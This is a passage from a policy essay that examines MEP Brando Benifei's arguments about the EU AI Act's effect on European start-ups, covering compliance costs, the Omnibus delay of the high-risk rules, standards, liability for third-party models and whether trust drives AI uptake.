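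ACT welcomed the change but objected that a substantive burden remains whatever the timetable. The law supports this objection, since a small provider may scale its quality system to its size, but Article 17 still requires the rigour needed to make the product comply. In the 2021 estimates, documents and record-keeping made up only 15% of the cost of the five requirements, so even a form that halved that cost would save about €2,200. Human oversight, robustness and accuracy accounted for 63%, and the Act does not ease these requirements for smaller firms.

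It makes sense to hold small firms to the same core duties as large ones, because a biased hiring tool can reject thousands of qualified applicants regardless of the size of the company that built it. Lower safety requirements for small providers would also make their products harder to sell to cautious employers. If those duties have to stay the same, the remaining ways to help are to make compliance easier to prove or to pay for some of it.

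### Public money and early preparation

Benifei told Alfieri that companies "will have to be supported by public funds" to develop safe and compliant products, and compared AI with other goods that carry the CE mark, such as toys and medical devices. He also told Publyon that the EU and member states should offer incentives to companies that join the AI Pact, the Commission's scheme to help companies prepare voluntarily before the rules apply.

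Neither the Act nor the Omnibus creates a fund for compliance costs, so any subsidy has to come from other EU programmes or national budgets. Practical help is also incomplete, since ACT was still asking for a proper compliance toolkit in August 2026. This is a significant gap in Benifei's case, because he said companies would need public support.

His call for early preparation drew more response, with more than 100 companies signing the AI Pact's first pledges in September 2024. Benifei argued that firms should not be "left stranded", as he said they had been when the GDPR arrived. But the Omnibus then delayed the deadline for hiring tools and similar systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so companies that had followed his advice paid for preparation earlier than they needed to.

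The Act also gives companies a reason to delay compliance. The high-risk rules will cover most systems on sale before the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A start-up could therefore save money by launching its hiring tool in November 2027, before the deadline, without first making it compliant, although the rules would apply once it significantly changed the tool's design.

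## Legal certainty and public trust as advantages for European firms

Sandboxes and lighter paperwork help individual companies, but Benifei's two remaining arguments concern the market as a whole. He says a single law for the entire EU spares start-ups from complying with many different ones. He also says testing and transparency make people trust AI and therefore use it, which can lead to a larger market and more public investment.

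### One law instead of many

The AI Act is a regulation, so the same rules apply directly in all 27 member states. In his *European Files* article, Benifei called this "an advantage not to be taken for granted". He contrasted it with the United States, where individual states have begun to regulate AI, creating a "legislative puzzle that is difficult for a start-up to tackle". In the *BioLaw Journal*, he described legal certainty as an essential condition for the sustainable adoption of technology rather than an obstacle to it.

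The start-up with the hiring tool can write one set of technical documentation and sell in Italy, Germany and Poland. An American competitor that sells in several states may have to check each state's definitions and duties, and recheck them whenever they change. Like other fixed costs, this takes a larger share of a small company's budget.

But the American competitor gets the same single rulebook once it enters the EU, so the European company has an edge mainly because it starts there. National authorities also enforce most of the high-risk rules, and they may interpret the same text differently. Benifei acknowledged in a November 2025 parliamentary debate that fragmentation was still very much present, and he asked for more resources and expertise for the AI Office, according to speeches collected by the small German party Partei des Fortschritts. A month earlier, he had called for a European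 Digital Authority to centralise more enforcement, which he described as a real simplification.

### Late standards and the request for a pause

A company also needs to know what the law requires of its product. The Act says a high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose, but it sets no acceptable error rate for a hiring tool. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in such details, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. Without them, a start-up has to choose its own tests and hope the authority accepts them.

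The standards would not be ready by the original deadline of August 2026. Niestadt (2026), in a briefing for Parliament's research service, also listed missing guidance and delays in naming national authorities and conformity assessment bodies. The Commission found through its consultations that these gaps had made compliance more burdensome than it had expected.

European chief executives asked in an open letter on 3 July 2025 for a two-year pause on obligations for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They warned that "unclear, overlapping" rules could threaten the EU's competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The Commission would not grant a general delay at that point. In November it proposed a delay for the high-risk rules, citing slow implementation by member states and companies' need for more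 time, as Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported.

In its proposal, the Commission conceded much of large companies' factual complaint about the high-risk stage, which weakens Benifei's argument, even though these companies have an interest in postponing rules that bind them. In 2025 the EU had a single law, but a company could not find out exactly how to comply with its high-risk rules.

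### Two meanings of legal certainty

Supporters of the delay all wanted legal certainty, but they disagreed about what would provide it. The Commission wanted to start the high-risk rules only after it had confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, with a final date in case they never came. Parliament preferred fixed dates, which the final law adopted.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
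|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and said fixed dates would ensure "predictability and legal certainty". CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had asked for the same dates. According to Niestadt, SME United, which represents smaller businesses, argued instead that the rules should not apply until small firms could rely on standards and official guidance.

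A fixed date lets a company plan its budget and recruitment, but it may arrive before the standards are ready. Linking the date to the standards ensures that companies have standards to follow, but nobody knows when the six months will start, and six months is not long. Many companies in DIGITALEUROPE's 2023 trial expected to need more than a year with final standards. The fixed date is probably better for them, but only if the standards come early enough. By that estimate, the makers of hiring tools would have needed final standards by December 2026.

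Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Three groups on the right accounted for 135 of the abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Parliament presented the postponement as a way "to prevent legal uncertainty". The governments adopted the law on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026), less than five weeks before the original deadline. For most of the first half of 2026, companies therefore could not be sure which date to prepare for.

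DIGITALEUROPE had warned about this in February. In its *AI omnibus* (2026), the association asked for a separate, fast-tracked law containing only the delay, which it said would give companies "immediate legal certainty". It feared that combining the delay with other changes would force lawmakers to accept a modest reform to get the delay in time.

The Omnibus created a new uncertainty for machinery makers. It removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules and gave the Commission until August 2028 to add equivalent AI safeguards to the EU's separate machinery law. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, called this a two-year limbo. They were worried about workers, such as the driver of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. But the forklift's manufacturer also has to design it without knowing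 the final rules.

### Did the delay help European companies?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the real problem, which the Omnibus missed, is that the Act over-regulates and places too many demands on high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes more cosmetic than real and said Brussels had only given itself more time. Parliament's researchers Fergurson and Sochacka (2026) described much the same outcome more favourably in *Plenary round-up*, writing that the law postponed parts of the Act without affecting its "core provisions and risk-based approach".

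Raposo is right that the hiring start-up will face nearly the same duties in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026. The delay won't satisfy a company that objects because the duties are too demanding, but if the standards arrive, it could satisfy one that objects because nobody has explained how to meet them.

The opposite criticism is that the delay punished companies for preparing early. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but a company that had already done the work gets little of that and loses a commercial advantage. A start-up that made its hiring tool compliant in 2025 could have expected all its rivals to bear similar costs from August 2026, but it now has to compete for another 16 months with companies that have not yet paid them. Having seen one deadline move at the last moment, its founders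 may well wait before preparing for the next.

Benifei does not appear to have replied directly to the chief executives, but he did respond to the Omnibus. Six days after the Commission proposed it, he told Parliament that it was right to cut bureaucracy for SMEs and start-ups. He called it unacceptable to deregulate, reduce transparency or delay measures that people were expecting. This fits what he had said in October, when he wanted simplification to concentrate on start-ups and smaller companies. (In the same exchange he said "I pushed" for mandatory sandboxes, so he claims some personal credit for them.)

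How he voted on the final text is less clear. His Socialist group cast 114 votes in favour and 4 against, with 11 abstentions. MP of the Week's *Brando BENIFEI* (2026), a page on a site that tracks MEPs' meetings, lists him as a shadow rapporteur on the Omnibus, meaning he followed the negotiations for his group. Neither fact shows how he voted or whether he had changed his mind about the delay.

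### Liability for another company's model

The law is also not fully clear on who pays when AI causes harm. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims obtain evidence and prove their case. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Benifei and Axel Voss, a German conservative, wrote to the Commission that year asking it to revive an updated version, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*.

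He returned to the subject in his October 2026 interview with Jahangir. He argued that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that the withdrawal left victims struggling to prove fault and causation, especially when a system acts autonomously (summarised in Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

The gap matters to European companies because many build on models from much larger firms. If an update to the underlying model makes the hiring tool mark down older applicants, a rejected applicant will probably sue the employer or the start-up, since she may never learn who supplied the model. The start-up then has to trace the fault to a model it cannot inspect and try to recover its losses under a contract the supplier wrote.

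*Europe struggles to address AI liability*, by CEPA, a think tank that wants a single set of European liability rules, says that small businesses that adopt AI bear most of the risk, along with citizens. *AI Liability Directive*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, proposes joint and several liability, which would let a victim claim the full amount from any of the responsible companies. Those companies would then split the cost among themselves. The firm also suggests a ban on unfair contract terms, which Parliament sought in the AI Act but did not get.

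Reviving the 2022 proposal alone would help the start-up less, because making it easier for the applicant to prove her case would help her against the start-up as well as the supplier. The start-up would benefit mainly from rules on how companies share the cost afterwards. Benifei's reported remarks were about victims, so this part of the argument relies more on CEPA and Simmons & Simmons than on him.

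Opponents say existing law is sufficient. Arba Kokalari, a co-rapporteur on the Omnibus, told Parliament in October 2026 that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that national governments had been reluctant to advance the directive and that no agreement had been in sight. He also pointed to the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*.

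The revised directive makes software producers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. But it covers harm such as injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, so an applicant who unfairly missed out on a job would still have to rely on other, mostly national, rules. A European start-up therefore faces differing national rules on some liability claims, a version of the patchwork that Benifei says the AI Act spares it.

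### From trust to sales

Benifei told Publyon that the Act's objective was "building more trust for more uptake of AI". His favourite comparison is with the CE mark, which manufacturers put on products such as toys and household appliances to declare that they meet EU requirements. In *The European Files* he wrote that AI tools cannot spread widely without the kind of trust people place in appliances that carry the mark. He expects people to trust a system more if they can learn why it made a decision and how its developer trained it.

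In his most striking example, on the podcast that Mukherjee summarised, Benifei asked whether we "really want doctors to use AI systems that are not tested" to propose diagnoses and treatments. Few people would, but this is a better argument for testing in general than for the AI Act, because EU law on medical devices already required manufacturers of diagnostic software to provide evidence of safety and performance. The Act adds requirements, such as those on training data, logs and human oversight, that a hospital might well value.

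The CE mark is a closer comparison, because manufacturers of many ordinary appliances also assess their own products. People trust the mark partly because appliances rarely hurt them and authorities can take dangerous ones off the market. AI has no such record yet, and its failures can be harder to notice. A rejected job applicant, for example, seldom knows how the software scored everyone else. The mark will therefore need active enforcement. Some of the industry doubts its value for software, and DIGITALEUROPE wants to drop CE marking for software if it adds burden without improving safety.

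The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet test whether they create trust. Researchers disagree about the likely effect. Niestadt cites Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who argue that the Act could increase public trust and give companies the clarity to innovate with more confidence. She also cites Luca Holst and colleagues, who found that some transparency requirements may affect innovation and called for clearer legal definitions. Neither of these points is based on measuring how compliance affects a company's sales.

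People also have to know that the rules exist. Benifei told the podcast that public readiness was the first major hurdle and that institutions across Europe were not paying it enough attention, though he thought France and the Baltic states were ahead. The Commission's Omnibus proposal, by contrast, removed companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI and instead required the Commission and governments to promote such knowledge. This change was the largest single saving in the proposal, at almost €223 million.

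The next step in Benifei's argument, that trust leads people to use AI, is weaker than his wording suggests, and he has himself cited evidence against it. In a November 2025 speech on protecting children online, he cited a Save the Children figure that 42% of Italian teenagers had turned to a chatbot for comfort when sad or anxious. He meant it as a warning, but it also shows that AI can spread widely, even into people's private lives, without anything like a CE mark.

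Trust probably matters more to a hospital, bank or employer that will have to answer for a mistake. Researchers could test Benifei's point among such buyers by offering similar employers the same hiring tool, some with evidence of compliance and some without, and comparing how many buy it. A survey showing that organisations which trust AI also use it more would not prove his point, since good experience with a product can create trust too.

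If trust under the AI Act enlarges the market, European companies will still have to win the new customers, because an American provider that meets the same requirements can advertise the same compliance and may have a better-known product. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance has asked for a European preference in public procurement, which would direct some of the demand to local firms.

Benifei was more cautious about investment, telling Publyon only that trust "could" trigger more political will to support AI. The EU's plans for AI gigafactories came before the high-risk rules took effect, so trust created by those rules cannot explain them. Concern about falling behind the United States and China is a more likely cause. By November 2025 he was arguing directly for investment, and he warned that without it, one omnibus after another would leave Europe's competitiveness at risk.

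### The food and GDPR comparisons

Benifei also compares the AI Act with European food rules. He says people from other countries discover that the same companies sell healthier versions of their products in Europe, with fewer additives and colourings. He similarly credits the GDPR with many of the privacy improvements that users outside the EU have seen.

Both examples suggest that European rules can change what global companies sell, which benefits consumers, but they don't show that European companies gain. In the food example, the same company makes both versions and keeps the customer either way. If American technology companies improved their privacy protections because of the GDPR, they also removed a reason for customers to switch to a European rival.

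The research Draghi cited on the GDPR's cost to EU firms is evidence against Benifei's comparison, although a cost estimate does not include any customers that companies gained through better privacy. Benifei has offered examples of better products, but he would need evidence that such gains existed and outweighed the cost, particularly for start-ups.
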